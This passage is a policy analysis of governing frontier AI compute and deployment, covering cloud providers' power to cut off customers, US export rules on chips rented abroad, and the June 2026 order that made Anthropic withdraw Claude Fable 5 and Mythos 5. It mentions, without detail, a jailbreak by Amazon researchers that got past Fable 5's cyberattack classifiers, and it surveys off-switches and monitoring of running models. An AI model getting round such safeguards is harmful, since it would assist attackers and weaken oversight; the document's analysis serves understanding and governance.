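A developer that rents computing power may still be financially tied to its provider. In April 2026, Amazon committed up to $25 billion to Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. In return, Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose about $10 billion of revenue a year and damage its own investment. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google and Microsoft have also invested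 in Anthropic.

SpaceX has a different conflict of interest, since its xAI division competes with Anthropic. It might refuse service too readily, or for the wrong reason. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) finds such overlapping roles throughout the industry. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two thirds of the cloud market, and their parent companies supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the firms that rent from them. A regulator relying on such a provider's judgement would have to ask which of these interests had shaped it.

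### Work spread over several providers

A customer can also divide its work so that no provider sees all of it. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would be easy at the frontier. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If a reporting threshold lies just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it, each with a very large cluster to spare, which few companies can offer.

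Better training methods make it more practical to divide a training run among cloud providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, one of the small models that developers have trained over the internet. Its separate groups of chips exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, compared with about once a second in ordinary training. A developer could in principle rent each group from a different company. The paper finds that this would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information.

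*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance who takes this reasoning much further. In his view, AI compute is "just distributed computing", and governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general. INTELLECT-1 is far too small to show that anyone can train a frontier model this way, but it suggests that providers could become less able to see training.

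Using several clouds is no sign of wrongdoing, because legitimate customers do it too. Anthropic deliberately uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which gives it more flexibility if one of them runs short of capacity, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. None of these companies can calculate Anthropic's total compute from its own records. Using several clouds also makes one provider's refusal less effective, because the developer can move some of its work to the others.

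Heim and Egan propose that providers use software to compare their lists of customers near the threshold, revealing only the names that match. The government might have to organise this, since competition law restricts what rival companies can tell each other about their customers. Each provider would also need a reliable way to recognise training on its chips in order to compile a useful list.

### When providers have cut customers off

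Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer that breaks its rules, and large providers have used this power in public disputes.

In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing American diplomatic cables. Amazon cited its terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to their content and ensure that it would not injure anyone.

In January 2021 Amazon suspended cloud service to Parler, a social network, for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence, which Amazon's acceptable use policy prohibited. Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct the problem. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, because the contract also allowed immediate suspension after a breach.

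In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It had learned of the unit's activities from *The Guardian*, which reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records but did not open the customer's files. Its president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

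None of these cases concerned a training run. In each, the customer was using the provider continuously, so it felt the refusal immediately.

The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer is Elon Musk's threat that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" it leases to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceX leased to Anthropic in May 2026, has about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, which Anthropic can use for both training and inference, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement contained no clause reserving the right Musk described. It is also not obvious how SpaceX would decide that Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity.

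Musk later described a more ordinary way to end the lease. It runs for 180 days, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He said that SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became very scarce. In posts quoted by Willison, he said he had been content to lease them because xAI had already moved its training to another site.

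Ninety days is a long time for a cluster of this size. If each GPU did as much work as an H100 at 40 per cent of its rated speed on 16-bit numbers, Anthropic could perform this many operations between receiving notice and leaving:

220,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁶.

That is almost seven times the threshold in Executive Order 14110. To stop a training run, a provider would need a contract clause allowing immediate suspension, as Amazon had with Parler. If it had to wait out the notice period, it could prevent the next run but probably not stop the current one.

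### The proposed rule of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (rented computing hardware). They and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a large AI model, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The Commerce Secretary could also restrict customers from particular countries.

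The proposal was based on two presidential orders, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) explains. One, from January 2021, was about foreign hackers who rent American servers. The other, Executive Order 14110, added the reporting of AI training. The rule would therefore have covered far more than AI. It would have required a foreign shop renting a server for its website to prove its identity, but not an American company training a frontier model.

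i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected to this scope. It also argued that the rule did not explain what an adequate "risk-based" check would involve, and that it misjudged how much some providers can know about customers. A provider that sells through a reseller, for example, may never deal with the final user. Heim and colleagues preferred a narrower scheme that would cover only frontier-scale compute but include American customers.

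Public comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the rule seems to have gone no further. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, describes it as proposed but not enacted. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The 2021 order, which he signed at the end of his first term, still gave Commerce a basis for the identity checks. But in September 2025 Ramzanali was asking Congress to legislate KYC requirements for cloud companies.

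### Privacy and market power

The proposals would give governments a new source of information about private companies, which they might misuse. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and that in 2022 American authorities ordered Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because of such powers. A foreign developer might reasonably avoid American clouds if it expected the US government to obtain its training schedule.

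They reply that the scheme would collect little data and share even less. It would cover a small number of large companies, rely mostly on data that providers already hold, and in many cases require a report only when a provider suspected a violation. This is a fairly good answer for large training runs, but a weaker one for inference, where a useful check would probably have to examine what individual people were asking.

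The other objection is that customer checks would strengthen companies that are already too powerful. Compliance would cost small providers more, relative to their size, than it would cost Amazon. Large providers would also gain an official reason to study the work of developers they compete with, which Ramzanali argues they already have an incentive to do. To limit the burden, Heim and colleagues propose exempting providers without frontier-scale clusters. They also propose regulating the providers themselves, with spot checks and possibly licences, and giving developers a way to appeal.

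Ramzanali would go further by separating cloud businesses from their parent companies' other activities and requiring them to treat customers neutrally. Neutrality would protect Anthropic from a provider that wanted to help its own AI division, but it would also make the provider less free to turn away a developer it considered reckless. As the law treats cloud companies more like utilities, their refusals have to rest more on government rules.

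## Can export law reach chips rented across a border?

American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the United States or move between foreign countries. If a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Indonesia, the chip stays in Indonesia and only data crosses the border. For four years the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China but left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips abroad. The BIS rule of 19 November 2026, which also tightened the checks on foundries, was the first serious attempt to stop those rentals.

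### Why renting was not exporting

BIS's old position was that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to its regulations. It reached this conclusion in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

It took a similar view of software. A company exports a program if it sends a copy abroad or lets foreigners download one, but not if foreigners only use the program remotely on an American server and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Customers who rent a chip are in much the same position, since they get the results of their calculations but not the chip or any knowledge of how to make one.

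When the opinion was issued in 2009, nobody was training frontier models on rented chips. But once the chip controls began in 2022, the opinion meant that a Chinese company could still rent as many H100s as it could afford, even though it could not buy them.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes several such arrangements, all of which were legal. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years at a time.

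BIS could have used its chip export licences to set conditions on remote access, but Tan notes that it did not do so under either President Biden or President Trump. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began to map the rentals in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration made one limited attempt to restrict cloud access. In its last days it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models.

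BIS never enforced the rule. When BIS repealed it in November 2026, it also removed model weights from its list of controlled items, according to Morrison Foerster. The new rule restricts the computing that produces weights, but a company that trains a model on rented chips abroad faces no general American licence requirement for copying the weights home.

### What the new rule requires

Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. An expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen this happen before.

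Suppose a server maker wants to ship Nvidia chips to a data centre in Japan. It has to consider four things:

1. *The data centre's customers.* The rule concerns companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The exporter and the data centre both have to look for direct and indirect ownership.
2. *The amount of compute.* The limit is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the ratings of all the chips that such customers can use. Linked data centres count together. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if their networks let them pool their machines, divide up work and copy data to one another as if they were a single facility.
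3. *What the exporter knows.* It needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide more than the limit. In American export law this includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking.
4. *The purpose.* Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

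If the shipment needs a licence, BIS will consider the application case by case. The seller can't avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Export rules often exempt foreign products with a small share of American content, but this one does not.

It is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. BIS refers in its explanation to compute for "an entity" with a Chinese parent, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit only if they were counted together. The consultation closes on 19 January 2027, and the law firm advises companies to comment on how BIS adds up compute.

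A second requirement depends on the destination. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Amazon can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The exemption covers only the destination requirement, so Amazon would still need a licence if it planned to rent more than the limit to Alibaba.

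BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter licensing and other penalties.

### Licensing the chip, not the rental

BIS wrote the rule as an end-use control, which requires a licence based on what an item will be used for. The licence covers exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chip, and it is required when the chip will be rented to a Chinese company. The rule does not treat remote access itself as an export, though AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes it that way.

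This means BIS does not have to argue that a rental is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 and 2014 position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. The legal method is familiar, because BIS already requires licences for otherwise ordinary goods if the exporter knows they will go into missiles or nuclear weapons. The rule does not cover rentals below the limit.

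The method also lets BIS regulate some chips after delivery. In export law, a "transfer" can be a change in how an item is used, even if it stays in the same building. If a Japanese operator bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and rented them all to Tencent a year later, it would then need a licence, whether or not it had bought the chips directly from the exporter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had nine months earlier described restrictions on remote access as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing the use of compute over time.

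BIS has a less obvious basis for regulating an operator that was already serving Tencent before the rule, since neither the chips nor their use has changed. BIS gives such operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions would affect an operator's future purchases more directly than its present service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether earlier deployments were lawful "significant but contestable".

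The threat of losing access to Nvidia's chips may work anyway. A data centre company that wants to expand needs a steady supply of new chips, and losing that supply could cost it more than losing one large customer. An operator with no plans to expand has less to fear, and could keep serving a customer whose contract has years left.

### What fits under the limit

An H100's exact rating is about 15,800 TPP, slightly below the rounded figure of 16,000 used earlier. The limit therefore equals:

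12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A frontier training cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs is between 13 and 130 times as large. If the 760 chips sustain 40 per cent of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, they perform:

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take:

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or just over a year.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take these chips more than ten years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. But DeepSeek-V3 needed only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same chips could perform in under four months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent, without anyone needing a licence, enough compute to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open-weight models in early 2025. It can also fine-tune larger models trained by others.

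The same 760 chips can run a large model many times over. A model with 1 terabyte of weights fits on sixteen H100s, so there is room for:

760 ÷ 16 = 47 copies, with 8 chips to spare.

The limit would allow about twice as many with H200s. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so eight of them can hold the model. TPP measures only processing power, so the limit does not account for the memory that makes a chip good at inference.

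If one copy can answer 500 people at once, as assumed earlier, 47 copies could answer 23,500. That is enough for a service with about 2.3 million users if 1 per cent of them are waiting at the busiest moment. The imaginary service with 300 million users needed 6,000 copies, which would fill 128 data centres at the limit.

The rentals Tan describes are much larger than this limit. A B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so 333 of them reach it. Tencent's 15,000 chips come to 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, at the same rating, come to nearly seven times.

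### Does the rule distinguish training from inference?

The control sets the same legal limit on training models and running them. BIS says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, but it justifies the control by the danger of "training or running" them. An operator doesn't have to determine what a Chinese customer is doing with the chips, except when the customer claims the exemption for recommender systems. This makes the rule easier to apply than one that depended on recognising a training run.

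In practice the rule probably obstructs training a model more than serving it to users. Suppose a developer rented 700 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators. To train one model on all of them, it would have to connect the sites so that they could exchange results, which would be slow and might make them "linked data centres". To serve users, it could put separate copies of the model at each site. An operator that balanced requests between its own sites would also be linking them, but the developer could direct its users to the unrelated operators itself. It is unclear whether BIS would then treat those operators as linked.

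Each operator would see only a modest customer with 700 chips, unless all twenty compared their customer lists. Shell companies, which Tan warns can conceal who owns a customer, could defeat even that comparison. Tan also warns that a virtual private network can hide where a customer connects from.

### The first weeks

Companies reacted before the first deadline. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order, according to Nanos and colleagues. Operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia had stopped supplying, and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

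SemiAnalysis, the firm where Nanos works, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Tencent's contract gives a rough idea of how many chips this involves. It works out at:

$1,200,000,000 ÷ 15,000 = $80,000 per B200.

At that price, the affected business would cover:

$12,580,000,000 ÷ $80,000 ≈ 157,000 chips.

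That is more than the larger of Barnett's two figures for a frontier training cluster. But other contracts may differ in length and price, some delayed projects may go ahead under licence, and some customers may not be Chinese. The figure measures disruption to the cloud business, not how much compute Chinese developers have lost.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that these developers also face pressure from American AI companies, which are clamping down on methods the Chinese firms have long relied on. No one yet knows how many operators will apply for licences, how many BIS will grant, or what it will do to those that ignore the February deadline.

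### Where Chinese companies may go next

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This fits the arithmetic above, because a developer could gather its chips at home into one large cluster and serve foreign users from small rentals abroad, each below the limit.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that most of them probably went to China. Because the H20 suits inference better than training, a company that owns many might prefer to use them to serve its Chinese customers and look for training capacity elsewhere. Its choice will depend on how many better chips it can get from Huawei, from smugglers, or under licence.

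Rhodium Group, a research firm, has tried to estimate what is at stake nationally. In one of its scenarios, the United States enforces controls on remote access, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. The compute installed in the United States would then be 12 times what Chinese firms can use in 2027, instead of 6 times. With the American total unchanged, that means halving the Chinese one:

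1/6 ÷ 1/12 = 2.

By 2030 the ratio might rise to 17 if China's chip industry does badly, or fall to 5 if it does well. These scenarios combine three policies, so they do not show how much remote access contributes by itself. The wide range suggests that Chinese chip production will eventually matter more than whether foreign data centres obey the rule.

### Data centres inside the United States

The November rule does not cover data centres in the United States. A chip that Nvidia sells to an American company for use there is not an export, even if the company is a subsidiary of a foreign parent. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. It may also rent from an American cloud company.

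In May 2026 Tan thought Chinese companies were probably already renting chips in American data centres, though there was much less evidence of this than of rentals in Southeast Asia. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has allowed the practice under both Biden and Trump. Tan suggests that Chinese companies usually preferred other countries because American intelligence agencies have more power to collect information inside the United States. He also warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage these companies to move to American ones. BIS has since imposed that restriction, so the number of Chinese customers in American data centres could well rise.

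The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over both. It would expand the legal definition of an export to include remote access to compute, so that a licence could apply to the service itself. BIS could then require an American provider to stop serving a Chinese customer in Virginia, even if no chip had moved or changed its use. Providers would have to verify their buyers and end users, and would face civil and criminal penalties for violations.

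The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024 as part of a larger package on China, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version with support from both parties. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation. Enacting the bill would not by itself end any rental, because BIS would first have to write regulations using the new power.

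Mike Lawler, who sponsored the bill, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. The basic argument for the bill is that if China's use of a chip is dangerous, it is hard to see why the chip's location should matter. Location does matter for some uses, such as a weapon that must work without an internet connection, but a company can train a frontier model just as well on chips in another country.

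### The case for leaving cloud access open

Tan believes the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it keeps restricting China's access to frontier AI. But his article also gives several reasons for waiting, some of which the November rule has made obsolete.

One objection to cutting off Chinese companies' chip rentals is that the United States can do it only once. While the rentals continued, Washington could threaten to end them if Chinese AI became more dangerous, and Chinese companies had less reason to switch to domestic chips. Ending them early gives up that leverage for what may be a small gain. BIS has now used much of its leverage, though it can still bargain over individual licences, and American data centres remain open to Chinese customers.

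China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and the American defence industry depends on them.

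Tan is also unsure whether the problem was large enough to justify these risks. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but were far too few to train one. That argument is reasonable for INF Tech but not for Tencent, whose 15,000 B200s fall within the range of a frontier training cluster. BIS set its limit well below both chip counts. Tan had suggested examining licence applications only for clusters large enough to train a frontier-scale model, which would have affected far fewer data centres.

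The cost of checking customers might lead foreign operators to choose Chinese chips instead. The United States could then lose influence over an important region, since Southeast Asia's market for shared data centre space may grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. China has too few AI chips to export many now, so the danger is greater for the 2030s than for 2027. Host governments may also object to American officials deciding whom a data centre on their territory can serve.

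Cloud access may also let American intelligence agencies see some of China's AI development. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they technically can. Tan leaves open whether this information is worth more than the compute China gains.

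This argument supports access through American providers rather than cloud access in general, because American agencies have far less power to monitor or cut off the customers of a Malaysian-owned data centre. It points towards Rhodium Group's other scenario, in which the United States makes a deal with China and directs Chinese demand to the large American cloud companies. Washington could then monitor the customers and threaten to cut them off. But Chinese companies would have more compute in the meantime, and the American advantage would fall from a peak of seven times to between three and five times by 2030.

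## Who can switch off a model already in use?

The November rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, but it does not withdraw any particular model. The US government had done that five months earlier, on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone within five hours, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. This episode is the best available test of the claim that deployment can be controlled.

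### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against cyberattacks, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and block suspicious ones. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. The rest happened quickly (times are Eastern):

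| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy describes the jailbreak to Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access to both models |
| 26 June | Commerce frees Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations |
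| 30 June | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

A source at Anthropic described the 90-minute deadline in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and said the callers gave no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. The callers gave the deadline by phone, but the letter that followed took effect immediately.

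Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including Anthropic employees, but left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic withdrew them for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality as they connected, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

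Mythos was easier to control selectively because Anthropic knew who was using it. Some weeks before the letter, the government had asked the company to cut off one foreign telecommunications firm from an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic quickly did so, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. In the partial release of 26 June, Lutnick similarly listed the organisations that, along with their foreign staff, could use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic did not know the nationalities of Fable 5's public users, so it could only leave that model on or turn it off for everyone.

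### Why the order ended

The two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Many less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model tested could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its own product was at issue, but the results suggest that the shutdown denied attackers very little.

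Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government computing power for official research, earlier access to its most capable models and quicker warnings about jailbreaks. By 26 June Lutnick had concluded that safeguards against "diversion risks" were adequate for the approved users of Mythos 5, and four days later his department lifted the controls altogether. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change.

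### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

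Notices of the second kind, called "is informed" letters, are private, and BIS can issue them without consulting the public. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

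Neither provision fits the order well. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadian and Chinese citizens alike. And BIS's old position was that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that letting foreigners inside the United States use a model counts as an export only if it "releases" technology to them. BIS said in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and a Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code.

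The government might reply that a determined user can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). But the regulations already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from it to the original code.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a stronger argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might itself be controlled. That could justify blocking such answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from harmless ones.

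Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter whether his department had followed the public notice procedure in the same statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it. BIS avoided the same difficulty in its November rule on rented chips by requiring a licence for the chip rather than for remote access to it.

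### The developer asked, and the clouds complied

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The cloud companies that sold the models acted afterwards, in response to Anthropic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted a notice at 9:26 pm Eastern Time, about four hours after the letter arrived, saying "Anthropic has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions (preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). GitHub (2026), the software platform owned by Microsoft, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant "following Anthropic's announcement". Vercel, which resells access to many companies' models, cited the government's directive itself in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*.

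The government therefore acted through the developer, and the infrastructure companies carried out the developer's decision. Amazon had unusual influence as both a host and a major investor. When its researchers found the jailbreak, it gave a warning, but Herrera and Nolan do not describe any attempt by Amazon to remove Fable 5 from its own service. Amazon seems to have learned of the problem by testing the model, as any skilled customer could have, rather than from the billing records or power measurements that only a host can see.

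The episode supports the claim that deployment can be stopped quickly. The order ended a public service the same evening, whereas a foundry's refusal could take 40 weeks to affect a data centre. The episode gives much less support to the idea that hardware suppliers are the ones who can stop deployment, because the service ended when Anthropic, a San Francisco company with a large business to lose, obeyed an order it considered unjustified.

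*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a few vetted partners first, at the government's request. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against companies that ignore the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release. If that threat is enough, developers will negotiate before they release a model, so the government will seldom need to withdraw one.

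### How a host could do it alone

If Anthropic had refused, Commerce could have tried sending similar letters to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with the same doubts about its authority. AWS (2026) was offering Fable 5 in two ways. Amazon ran one of them, Bedrock, within its own infrastructure. Anthropic operated the other, Claude Platform on AWS, and used Amazon for billing and logins. To withdraw the model from a service like Bedrock without the developer's help, a host would need to take roughly these steps:

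1. Find every name and route that leads to the model, including automatic routes between regions.
2. Refuse new requests, by removing customers' permission to use the model or cutting their quotas to zero.
3. Cancel capacity reserved for particular customers and stop any automated agents still running.
4. Warn resellers, whose own products may call the model without their users knowing.
5. Shut down the running copies and lock or erase the weights on its servers.

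The first two steps use controls that cloud companies already operate for billing and security. But all five steps together would remove only one product from one cloud, and customers could still buy the model from Anthropic or another host. To stop Anthropic's own service, the host would have to cut off the chips it rents to Anthropic, as providers have done to smaller customers under their contracts.

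Anthropic would then have to move the work elsewhere. The weights would be the easy part. If they came to 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, a connection carrying 10 gigabits per second could send a copy in:

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

It would also need enough free chips, software written for that type of chip, and a way to redirect its customers. Its safeguards would have to move too. For Fable 5, that means running the classifiers and keeping users' prompts and answers for up to 30 days so Anthropic can look for misuse.

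Chips are likely to be the bottleneck. Take the imaginary service that needed 96,000 of them, and suppose the developer had spread it evenly over three hosts. If one host refused to continue, the other two would have 64,000 chips, enough for two thirds of users at the busiest time. But a developer that used as much compute for research as for its customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, would have another 96,000 chips doing research. It could make up the shortfall by reassigning a third of them:

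96,000 ÷ 3 = 32,000 chips.

In that case the refusal would slow the developer's research, but its users might hardly notice. This assumes that the research chips belong to other hosts and can run the service's software. If all three hosts refused at once, the developer would have no research chips to fall back on. It could look for a host abroad, but Lutnick's letter had required a licence to export the models themselves to any country. The United States was not, however, enforcing any general control on model weights.

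### Twenty ways to control a running model

Anthropic cooperated. To find out what would work on someone who did not cooperate, Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring a model in use, verifying facts about it, or restricting it. It uses the same four levels as Ansari's paper on hardware. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a major provider already sells a product containing the necessary technology, "near-term" if it needs another two or three years of work, "requires R&D" if it needs five to ten, and "speculative" if nobody has built a production version.

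| Purpose | Currently deployable | Near-term | Requires R&D | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The seven enforcement mechanisms include licences for individual customers, limits on where a model runs, caps on each customer's use, and an off-switch. Methods of proof are less advanced. A cryptographic certificate showing which model produced an answer, for example, still needs research and development.

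Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, AWS. The documentation dates from 22 May 2026, three weeks before Lutnick's letter, so the episode was an unplanned test of the ratings. The off-switch worked, as its rating implied. Ansari also rated account identification and geographical limits as currently deployable, and Anthropic had versions of both, but neither could distinguish a Canadian in California from an American. Ansari warns that the top rating means only that a mechanism has a commercial basis, not that it would satisfy a regulator.

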